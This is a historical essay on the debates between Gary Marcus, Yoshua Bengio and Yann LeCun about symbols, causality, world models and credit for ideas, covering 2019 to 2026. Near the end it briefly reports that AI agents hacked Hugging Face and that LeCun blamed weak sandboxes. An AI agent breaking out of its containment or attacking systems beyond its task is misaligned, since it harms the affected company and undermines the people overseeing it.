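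Others thought symbols should handle System 2 reasoning. At a conference in early 2020, Kahneman said that System 2 "does involve certain manipulation of symbols". In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) took this as support for combining deep learning with a separate layer for reasoning. But Kahneman was describing human thought, and Bengio could accept the description while expecting a neural network to learn the manipulation. In December 2020, Kahneman said that the idea of two systems "may have been adopted more than it should have been", according to *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022).

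### Bengio's research program

Bengio had begun working out how a network might reason deliberately in Bengio (2017), *The Consciousness Prior*. By consciousness he meant only awareness of something at a given moment. He proposed one network that reads each new observation s<sub>t</sub> and updates a large internal state, and another that picks out a few elements of that state:

h<sub>t</sub> = F(s<sub>t</sub>, h<sub>t−1</sub>)

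c<sub>t</sub> = C(h<sub>t</sub>, c<sub>t−1</sub>, z<sub>t</sub>)

Here h<sub>t</sub> is everything the system currently represents, c<sub>t</sub> is the small "conscious" part, and z<sub>t</sub> is random noise that lets it explore different thoughts. A third network checks whether an earlier thought is consistent with what happened later. The "prior" is the assumption that a few well-chosen variables are often enough for a useful prediction. For example, it may be easy to predict that a pile of blocks will fall off a table, even though nobody could predict where each block will land. Training would push the first network toward representations that allow such short, useful statements.

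Bengio reported no experiments in the 2017 paper, and he left an important problem open. A system trained only to make correct predictions can learn to focus on things that are trivial to predict. He suggested using the agent's ultimate reward to train its attention, but did not show that this would work.

Another part of the program was to divide a network into modules. In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019), Goyal, Bengio and colleagues proposed modules that run independently by default, compete for resources and exchange only limited information. If two balls roll across a table, a separate module could follow each, and the modules would need to communicate only when the balls collide. Each module should keep working when others change, so the system could reuse it in new situations.

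The third part concerned cause and effect. Goyal and Bengio contrast E = mc², which holds whatever else changes, with an equation in which a country's economy grows by 5% a year, which holds only while conditions stay the same. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019), Bengio, Deleu and colleagues proposed that a learner could discover causes by measuring how quickly it adapts when something changes.

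A small example shows why this could work. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and the street is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. A model with the correct causal direction, from rain to wet street, stores these three numbers. A model with the direction reversed stores how often the street is wet, and how likely rain is when the street is wet and when it is dry. Both models fit the data equally well. Then the climate changes, and it rains on 60% of days.

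| Quantity stored | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *Model in which rain causes wet streets* | | |
| Chance of rain | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of a wet street if it rains | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of a wet street if it doesn't rain | 10% | 10% |
| *Model in which wet streets cause rain* | | |
| Chance of a wet street | 26% | 58% |
| Chance of rain if the street is wet | 69% | 93% |
| Chance of rain if the street is dry | 3% | 14% |

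The first model has to relearn one number, while the second has to relearn all three, so the first should need fewer new examples. Bengio and colleagues used the speed of adaptation as a training signal. They represented the choice between causal structures with continuous variables, so that gradients could adjust it. The method assumes that a change affects only one or a few mechanisms. If the climate changed and the city also installed new drains, the first model would lose some of its advantage.

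### A rule and an unfamiliar name

Marcus wanted a hybrid system with explicit operations over variables, which differed from Bengio's approach. An example of a rule with variables is "if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z". Anyone who understands this rule and is told that Brillo is a parent of Tev and Tev is a parent of Munk can say that Brillo is Munk's grandparent, even though the names are invented.

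A basic network with a separate input for each name would fail. Even if its designers had reserved an input for Brillo, training would never have changed the weights leading from that input, just as training never changed the weights from the last digit in Marcus's experiment with even numbers.

In a hybrid, a neural network could read the sentences and turn them into PARENT(Brillo, Tev) and PARENT(Tev, Munk). A symbolic program would then set z to Munk, find that y must be Tev and x must be Brillo, and return the answer. Marcus describes the ingredients as variables (x), instances (Brillo), bindings that connect the two, and operations. The program works for any name because none of its steps depends on the name. However, the network has to translate the sentences correctly, and the system has to learn the rule or be given it. Marcus accepts that operations over variables do not explain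 learning, which is why he wants a hybrid rather than a purely symbolic system.

Bengio's approach relies on attention, the mechanism at the heart of transformers. The network represents each item with two vectors (lists of numbers), a key that works like a name or label and a value that holds the content. To look something up, it produces a third vector, called a query, and compares it with every key:

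Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK<sup>T</sup>/√d)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key. A query and a key that point in similar directions get a high score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network uses these weights to average the values. If the query means "Tev's parent" and the scores after division by √d are 4 for Brillo and 0 for two other people, the weights are about 96%, 2% and 2%, so the result is almost entirely Brillo's value. The network can find Munk's grandparent with two lookups, first for Munk's parent and then for Tev's.

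This lookup can work even if the network has never seen the name Brillo, as long as the keys describe each person's role. Goyal and Bengio therefore write that attention "implements variable binding". But the network has to learn such keys in training, whereas the symbolic program handles every name by design. The lookup is also approximate. If each of ten successive lookups passed on 96% of the right value and nothing corrected the errors, about 66% would remain. Goyal and Bengio acknowledge that current networks still need discrete types, firm choices between items, and a better way to reason about which pieces to combine.

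D'Avila Garcez and Lamb describe one option in between, logic tensor networks, which make logical rules part of the training objective. The network would give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and training would penalize it for rating both parent statements as true and the grandparent statement as false. This supplies the rule without a separate symbolic program, but the network may still follow it imperfectly.

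### What divided them

According to Marcus, Bengio talked in the debate about letting networks pass variables by name, as some older programming languages do. Marcus welcomed this as a sign that deep learning researchers were becoming friendlier to symbols. But when Bengio suggested naming variables in a 2017 paper, he denied that researchers should "return to the symbolic forms of knowledge representation". In the written exchange after the debate, he bet that versions of deep learning could do the symbol-like computation people do, using "a substrate very different from GOFAI" ("good old-fashioned AI"). He expected these systems to share some human limits, such as handling only a few levels of nesting, but also to learn, cope with uncertainty and avoid the enormous searches that made the older systems inefficient.

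Marcus replied in *The Next Decade in AI* that a network may manipulate symbols without its designers realizing it. They can find out by checking whether its parts correspond to variables, bindings and operations. He argued that if they do, the network's success is a victory for symbol manipulation as well as for neural networks, but if none of them do, it is a defeat for symbol manipulation.

This is a sensible test, but it weakens the case for building symbols in. If ordinary training can produce variables and bindings, Marcus is right that intelligence needs them, but they can be learned as Bengio proposed. Marcus also can't easily count attention as symbol manipulation, because GPT-2 was a transformer and he blamed its errors on the lack of machinery for manipulating symbols. Those errors are a problem for Bengio too, because if attention already binds variables, they show that binding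 them this way was not enough.

They also disagreed about how much knowledge a designer should build into a system. By Marcus's account, Bengio accepted convolution because it takes only "three lines of code", but he was wary of adding many more priors, especially ones that take more than a few bits to specify. Goyal and Bengio hope that a few principles, rather than an "encyclopedic list of heuristics", can explain intelligence. They compare priors to "training data in disguise", since a good prior reduces the number of examples a system needs. A flawed prior does the most harm when there is plenty of data.

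Marcus answered that more than 90% of the genome is active in brain development, and that a modest number of genes can specify complicated structures. This is a good reply to the worry about bits, because it shows that a short description can produce a rich starting state. It also fits Bengio's hope for a few compact principles. Goyal and Bengio wanted networks to assume that high-level variables play causal roles and that the same knowledge applies to many instances. Marcus's list of ten had similar entries on causality and operations over variables. Bengio was thus much more comfortable with innate machinery than LeCun had been in New York.

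Smith reports that the history of the different methods was another point of disagreement. Marcus had claimed in Nautilus that his 2012 article was, as far as he knew, the first to say that deep learning would not be a panacea. He wrote that six years later Bengio was "pretty much saying the same thing". The dates only partly support this. Bengio's paper on consciousness, which proposed connecting deep learning with classical AI, appeared in September 2017, five years after Marcus's article but before the New York debate. Their proposals also differed, since Marcus had described deep learning as one part of a larger collection of techniques, while Bengio wanted networks to acquire the missing abilities. Hybrids were already an old idea by 2012, and Marcus himself credits Ron Sun and Jude Shavlik with work on them in the 1990s.

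### The argument over the term "deep learning"

The debate continued in writing over the holidays. On December 26, Marcus published a post about "the deep learning pivot", and Bengio responded the same day. Marcus answered on December 27 with "A research program is not a set of techniques". Bengio posted his definition of deep learning that day, and Marcus wrote about the terminology again on January 1.

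Deep learning can mean a set of techniques, which people can test, or a research program, which is defined by its aims and can adopt new tools. If it means the networks researchers were using in 2019, then it had the weaknesses that Marcus and Bengio both described, and Bengio's new ideas were a change of direction. Goyal and Bengio describe it as a research program. They present the progress from basic networks to convolutional networks and then transformers as incomplete steps toward its "original goals", above all the discovery of layers of increasingly abstract representations. On this view, a network that names its variables is an improved form of deep learning.

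Both uses are reasonable, but switching between them causes confusion. The program could still succeed even if 2019 networks fail, but its flexibility doesn't make those networks any more reliable.

The definitions of deep learning also differed from one another. In MIT Technology Review's *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology's future* (2020), Marcus recalled Bengio saying that deep learning's only commitment was to being neurologically based. Marcus's summary is narrower than what Bengio wrote with Goyal. Danny Lange of the software company Unity, Marcus's opponent in the debate covered by that article, also defended deep learning but rejected attempts to imitate the brain. LeCun's 2018 definition was about gradients and did not mention the brain.

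### *The Next Decade in AI*

In February 2020, Marcus set out his own four-step program for building "robust" intelligence, meaning a system that can reliably apply what it knows to a wide range of problems, as an ordinary adult does.

The first was a hybrid architecture. Marcus pointed out that hybrids were already in use. Google Search, for example, combined neural networks with a symbolic database of facts. Another example was an OpenAI robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. A neural network controlled the fingers, but a conventional program called Kociemba's algorithm worked out the moves. According to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, others replied that with more training, the robot could have learned to solve the puzzle too. Marcus claimed that robust intelligence requires hybrids, but these examples show only that hybrids are useful.

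The second step was to give systems a large store of abstract knowledge, much of it about causes. Marcus expected a system to learn most of it, starting from innate frameworks for space, time and causality. With Ernest Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue, he had written general rules about containers, one of which was that a closed container completely surrounds a cavity. A robot with such rules might work out how to use an oddly shaped teapot with a hidden spout. Marcus knew of no system that could learn rules like these.

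The third step was reasoning. His best example was Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat launched in 1984 to write down common sense in formal logic. Cyc could draw subtle conclusions about what the characters in *Romeo and Juliet* knew and expected at each point in the story, but only after people had translated the story into logic by hand. The project had taken thousands of person-years of work, and in Marcus's words the payoff "has not been compelling".

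The fourth step was the cognitive model, which Marcus had found missing in GPT-2. He saw the same gap in Google's chatbot Meena, which named Avenged Sevenfold as both its favorite and its least favorite band. He thought systems could not build rich cognitive models automatically without the first three steps.

The program was most convincing about what a reliable system should be able to do. It gave much less guidance on how to build one, since its best examples of knowledge and reasoning depended on people writing formal logic. Marcus said that a system able to turn a plot summary into a detailed cognitive model by itself would be a major step forward. Current language models can answer searching questions about plot summaries, but it is still unclear whether they build a cognitive model to do so.

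### Common ground on AI risk

Marcus and Bengio did not repeat their debate the following year. At a second event in December 2020, Marcus moderated panels with 16 speakers on how to move AI forward. Since then, the two have often been on the same side in public discussions of AI's dangers. Both signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

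They came to this position with somewhat different concerns. At a TIME event where Bengio debated former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the moderator said Bengio wanted the world to treat extinction from AI as a global risk, like pandemics and nuclear war (TIME). Marcus had argued in 2020 that people should not trust AI they cannot count on to behave reliably. He later urged readers to press the European Union for real regulation of generative AI (Marcus, in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*). The two concerns are compatible, since a system can be both powerful and unreliable.

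In 2025 Marcus and Bengio co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a paper with 33 authors on how to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper divides cognition into ten areas, each worth 10% of the total, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. On reasoning about unfamiliar problems, the score rose from 0 to 7 out of 10. Both models scored 0 for storing new long-term memories.

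Marcus and Bengio could both support this definition without settling their technical argument, because the tests measure only what a system can do. A hybrid and a pure neural network with the same abilities would get the same score.

Bengio now also works at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI. On a panel about alternatives to scaling, he presented "scientist AI", which is meant to be honest and reliable (Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*). Marcus has long wanted reliability too, and neither man thinks more data and computing power alone will provide it. But these goals leave open whether designers must build in explicit symbols, as Marcus believes, or whether a network can learn to do the same work, as Bengio bet in 2019.

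## LeCun's criticism of language models and Marcus's claim to priority, 2022 to 2026

In March 2022 Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in Nautilus, an essay mainly against scaling. Researchers had found that language models predict text better, along a fairly smooth curve, as developers scale them up, and some expected this to lead to general intelligence. Marcus objected that the curve did not measure "genuine comprehension". He also thought the trend might not last, just as Moore's law for computer chips had arguably begun to slow. Marcus recalls that LeCun "trolled" the essay on Facebook. By September, Marcus was accusing LeCun of repeating his ideas without credit.

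### The exchange in Noema

LeCun gave a fuller answer on June 16, 2022, in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, an essay with Jacob Browning, a philosopher in his lab. They argued that critics had announced walls before, such as the need for labeled data, and that each had proved surmountable. The latest supposed wall was symbolic reasoning, which requires exact steps in the right order. For example, (3 − 2) − 1 is 0, but 3 − (2 − 1) is 2. Browning and LeCun accepted that neural networks did such reasoning unreliably. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle.

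They also wrote that everyone in deep learning considers symbol manipulation "a necessary feature for creating human-like AI". In their view, the real question was whether programmers have to build it in or a network can learn it, as children learn arithmetic.

In his reply in *Noema*, Marcus called this a walk-back. In 2015, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had ended a review in *Nature* by calling for new methods to "replace rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions". Christopher Manning, who had debated LeCun at Stanford, also saw "some evolution" in LeCun's position. Marcus denied ever saying that symbol manipulation must be innate. He had written in 2001 that a system might learn it, though he thought this unlikely. If a network did learn it, he would still count the result as a hybrid.

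LeCun's position had changed less than Marcus suggested. In 2015 he had rejected rules as the internal mechanism of thought, and he still did. Browning and LeCun treated symbols as cultural inventions, like words and maps, and wanted networks to use them correctly regardless of how they worked internally, whereas Marcus wanted variables and operations inside the system. Benzon (2022), in *My main response to LeCun's position paper*, noted that LeCun ended a long paper, posted eleven days after the Noema essay, by asking whether reasoning needs symbols at all. Marcus's better objection came from research on infants. Seven-month-olds pick up patterns like "ga ti ga" long before they learn to use maps or equations, and Browning and LeCun did not discuss this.

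### How LeCun's system would learn and plan

LeCun's paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" proposed an alternative to predicting words or pixels. An LLM predicts the next word by giving a probability to every word in its vocabulary, which might contain 50,000 words. This method fails for video because there are too many possible frames to give each one a probability. Even a grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, has 256<sup>784</sup> possible versions, a number with almost 1,900 digits. Predicting a single frame instead gave the blurry results that LeCun had described in 2017. Until about 2020 he had hoped that models that generate frames could avoid this problem. In September 2022 he called the results "a complete failure" in the ZDNET interview *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*.

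His joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which V-JEPA later applied to video, predicts a summary of the next frames. Let x be the part of a video that the system has seen and y the part that follows. An encoder network (Enc) turns each part into a list of numbers, and a predictor network (Pred) tries to work out the second list from the first. In simplified form, training reduces this error:

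error = ‖Pred(Enc(x), z) − Enc(y)‖²

Here z stands for whatever x does not determine, such as whether the car ahead will turn left or right. LeCun's example is a self-driving car passing trees and a pond. The encoder can keep the positions of other cars and drop the ripples and moving leaves, which are very hard to predict and don't matter for driving.

However, if the encoder gave the same list for every video, the prediction would always be right but the system would have learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse. One remedy from his group, VICReg, requires each number in the list to vary between inputs and to be uncorrelated with the others. LeCun admits that this is a rough measure of information. For example, two numbers that trace out a spiral when plotted against each other can be uncorrelated, even though a single quantity, the position along the spiral, determines both.

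A world model trained this way would be one of six modules. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, describe them as follows:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts how that state would change if the system acted in a certain way.
- The cost module scores the predicted states. One part is hard-wired and represents basic needs such as avoiding pain, while the other, the critic, learns to predict future costs.
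- Short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

The system plans by trying out actions in the world model before it takes any. Suppose a robot is at position 0 and its target is at 10. Its world model predicts that a move of length a will take it to position a, so the cost is (a − 10)². If the actor first proposes a = 4, the cost is 36, and it slopes downward as a increases, so the actor tries a longer move. Repeated adjustments might give 7, then 8.5, then 9.25. The network's weights do not change during planning. Engineers have used the same principle to plan rocket trajectories since around 1960, and LeCun told ZDNET he was "not claiming any novelty" for it.

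Planning by slopes requires every module to be differentiable, so that small changes inside it produce small, calculable changes in the result. LeCun's main technical objection to adding explicit logic is that it doesn't meet this requirement. In the AI Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he describes discrete logic as incompatible with gradient-based learning. He gave ZDNET the related example of a classifier, where a small change to the weights usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, until one decision flips and the number jumps. The slope therefore doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. A rule that returns only "true" or "false" causes the same problem. Marcus replied in Noema that symbols do not rule out differentiation. Logic tensor networks support his point because they use degrees of truth, but they also lose some of the exactness that makes rules attractive.

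### Marcus's accusation

In the ZDNET interview, LeCun described adding symbolic reasoning to neural networks as one of several misdirected ideas. He associated the idea with Marcus, who he said had "never contributed anything to AI" and had never written a peer-reviewed paper on the subject. The second claim was false, and ZDNET added an update listing five such papers, including Marcus's 1998 work on neural networks and two papers with colleagues on reasoning about containers.

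Marcus responded the next day with the essay *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, in which Marcus set LeCun's remarks beside his own earlier ones. Some of the pairs are close. LeCun said that current models might be a component of an intelligent system but lacked "essential pieces", and Marcus had called deep learning one tool among many in 2018. Other pairs are weaker:

- Marcus matched his statement that deep learning needs other techniques with a headline, which he acknowledged was not a quotation from LeCun.
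- Both men said that a better ladder will not get anyone to the moon. Marcus had written this in 2012, but he had introduced it as a paraphrase of "an old parable".
- Both men criticized reinforcement learning. But in Nautilus in 2018, Marcus had already described LeCun as "rightly critical" of deep reinforcement learning.

At that point Marcus did not allege plagiarism. He thought LeCun had "probably reached these conclusions honestly" after seeing current systems fail. He complained that LeCun gave him no credit, even though LeCun had attacked the 2018 paper and so clearly knew of it.

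In 2024 LeCun asked Marcus on LinkedIn "what idea" he was supposed to have adopted. Marcus answered in an open letter comparing his 2018 paper with a slide LeCun was using in his talks. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) headed a version of that slide "Machine Learning sucks!" and complained that supervised learning needs large numbers of labels and that reinforcement learning needs "insane amounts of trials". These complaints are poor evidence for Marcus's claim to priority, because LeCun had made both in his lecture of November 20, 2017, six weeks before Marcus's paper came out. Marcus had an earlier claim to the contrast with fast human learning, which he had drawn in his 1999 experiments with infants.

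Marcus escalated his accusation in November 2025, after *The Wall Street Journal* profiled LeCun as a lone dissenter. In *The False Glorification of Yann LeCun*, he accused LeCun of "plagiarism of ideas", a term he took from the US Office of Research Integrity. He extended the accusation to convolutional networks, pointing out that Kunihiko Fukushima had done the foundational work in 1979 and 1980, and that Wei Zhang and colleagues had trained such networks with backpropagation in 1988, a year before LeCun published. LeCun does not appear to have replied publicly to this essay.

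### Who said what first

The table compares early dated statements by the two men on the ideas in dispute.

| Claim | Marcus | LeCun | Had LeCun opposed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models are not enough | Fall 2019 | October 2020 | Yes, in 2019 |
| Scaling is not enough | February 2020 | October 2020 | Not clearly, though he attacked Marcus's 2022 essay |
| AI needs common sense | 2015, with Ernest Davis | November 2017 | No |
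| AI needs world models | 2019 | November 2017 | No, though Marcus says he dismissed the 2019 version |
| Some structure must be built in | 2001 | 1989 | Yes, in 2017 |
| AI needs symbol manipulation | 2001 | June 2022, in a weaker sense | Yes, in 2015 |

Marcus criticized language models about a year before LeCun did, and LeCun had called his criticism a "rear-guard battle". But Marcus also claimed in 2025 that LeCun became sharply critical in public only when ChatGPT overtook Meta's work, and LeCun had criticized language models publicly before ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. On October 27, 2020, he wrote on Facebook that trying to reach machine intelligence by scaling up language models was "like building high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon". The Next Web's *Facebook's chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is 'not very good'* (2020) quotes the post. In August 2022, LeCun and Browning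 wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Marcus quoted that sentence in September 2022, while complaining that LeCun already agreed with him.

Marcus's best evidence for a later change is that in November 2022 LeCun praised Galactica, Meta's language model for science, as "amazing work". Meta withdrew the model's public demo within days. But LeCun could consistently think a language model was useful and doubt that it would lead to human-level intelligence. His 2020 post had also described GPT-3 as "perhaps mildly useful as a creative help". His tone became harsher after ChatGPT, when, according to Marcus, he began calling LLMs an "off-ramp".

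Their reasons also differ. LeCun mainly objects that text contains too little of what people and animals learn by watching the world, so he wants to train systems on video. Marcus mainly objects that LLMs lack a dependable internal record of what a text describes. In 2018, he doubted that training on video would be enough to fix such problems.

Marcus wrote in 2025 that he was "probably the first person" to doubt scaling publicly, and cited his March 2022 essay. LeCun's airplane post is 17 months older than that essay, so Marcus would have done better to cite his February 2020 remark about "waiting for a miracle", which predates LeCun's post by eight months. In another ZDNET interview, *Meta's LeCun is finally coming around to the things I said*, Marcus said his main point of agreement with LeCun was that scaling is not enough. LeCun values scaling more than Marcus does, though. He told ZDNET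 that "there's no question we should scale" and that any system with common sense would have to be big.

Marcus's claim to priority is weakest on world models. LeCun's November 2017 lecture already described machines that would learn common sense by predicting video, and Marcus discussed that plan in his 2018 paper. LeCun told ZDNET he had been arguing for seven or eight years that supervised and reinforcement learning were insufficient. Marcus and Davis have an earlier claim on common sense, since they warned in 2015 that programs relying on patterns of words seemed unlikely to acquire enough of it. But they wanted explicit knowledge about things like containers, whereas LeCun wants a network to form its own representations.

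LeCun was inconsistent about built-in structure. He recommended it in 1989, told Chalmers in 2017 that none of Marcus's ten candidates had to be innate, and in 2022 proposed an architecture with six built-in modules. He also told ZDNET that a learning system needs "the right prior, the right architecture, the right structure". Marcus can fairly count this as movement toward his view. But the modules mostly differ from what Marcus had asked for, because none comes with a concept of objects, causes or variables. The hard-wired cost resembles the last item on Marcus's list, weighing costs against benefits, but LeCun had already agreed in February 2018 that reward should be innate.

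Marcus's statement that LeCun has "probably never cited" his critiques is also too strong. Browning and LeCun discussed his criticism at length and named two of his books. Dawid and LeCun cited his book with Davis, *Rebooting AI*, in a footnote on logical reasoning. In both texts, LeCun and his coauthor were disagreeing with Marcus about hybrids. Neither text credits him as an early critic of language models, so that part of his complaint is justified.

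Many of these ideas are older than either man's work on them. Marcus credits John McCarthy with raising the problem of common sense in the late 1950s, and Jürgen Schmidhuber with proposing world models for neural networks in 1990. In his 2022 paper, LeCun cites the psychologist Kenneth Craik's 1943 book *The Nature of Explanation*, a 1969 textbook on optimal control by Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho, and one of Schmidhuber's papers. He told ZDNET that a couple of ideas in the paper might be new and that he claimed no priority for most of it. Schmidhuber replied that LeCun had listed "main original contributions" that were not original. The journalists Heikkilä and Heaven (2022), in *Yann LeCun has a bold new vision for the future of AI*, introduced the paper as a work that "pulls together old ideas".

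This history supports the complaint that LeCun gives too little credit, but makes it harder to show that he took the ideas from Marcus. By the definition Marcus quotes, plagiarism requires appropriating another person's idea. LeCun could have reached the same conclusions from older work or from his own failed experiments, as Marcus had thought likely in 2022. Marcus's 2025 essay gives more examples of predecessors LeCun had neglected, but no evidence that LeCun got his views on language models from Marcus.

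### Where they stood in late 2026

LeCun left Meta and in December 2025 co-founded AMI Labs, a Paris company that has raised about $1 billion. It is building world models for industry, according to Constantin's *'I think he's completely deluded'* (2026). In January 2026 he warned that the industry's focus on LLMs was leading to a dead end (Courant Institute, *Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry Is Heading Toward a "Dead End"*, 2026). His warning is close to what Marcus had meant by a wall, and it is open to the objection Browning and LeCun made in 2022 that betting against deep learning had never succeeded.

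The two men disagree more about the dangers of AI. In October, LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said such agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He considered the incidents "totally preventable". Marcus has argued for regulation, and asked a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 for safety reviews before companies release AI systems widely. LeCun's view that the incidents were preventable is not an argument against such rules, since many safety rules exist to make companies prevent avoidable failures.

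In 2026 AI systems also solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Neither man appears to have explained these results in detail, but their earlier arguments suggest different explanations. In his 2024 letter, Marcus cited DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, in which a language model suggests additions to a geometry diagram and a symbolic program works out what follows from them, as a success for neurosymbolic AI. The same explanation fits newer systems better where symbolic programs help find the proof than where a network finds it and a program only checks it.

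LeCun wrote on his 2024 slide that generative prediction works only for "text and other discrete modalities". Mathematics is written in discrete symbols, so success in mathematics is compatible with his view that such systems understand the physical world poorly. That success is much harder to reconcile with Dawid and LeCun's 2023 claim that machine learning systems "cannot reason or plan". Marcus's 2022 evidence is also out of date. He had pointed out in Noema that Minerva, then one of the best systems at mathematics, still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers.
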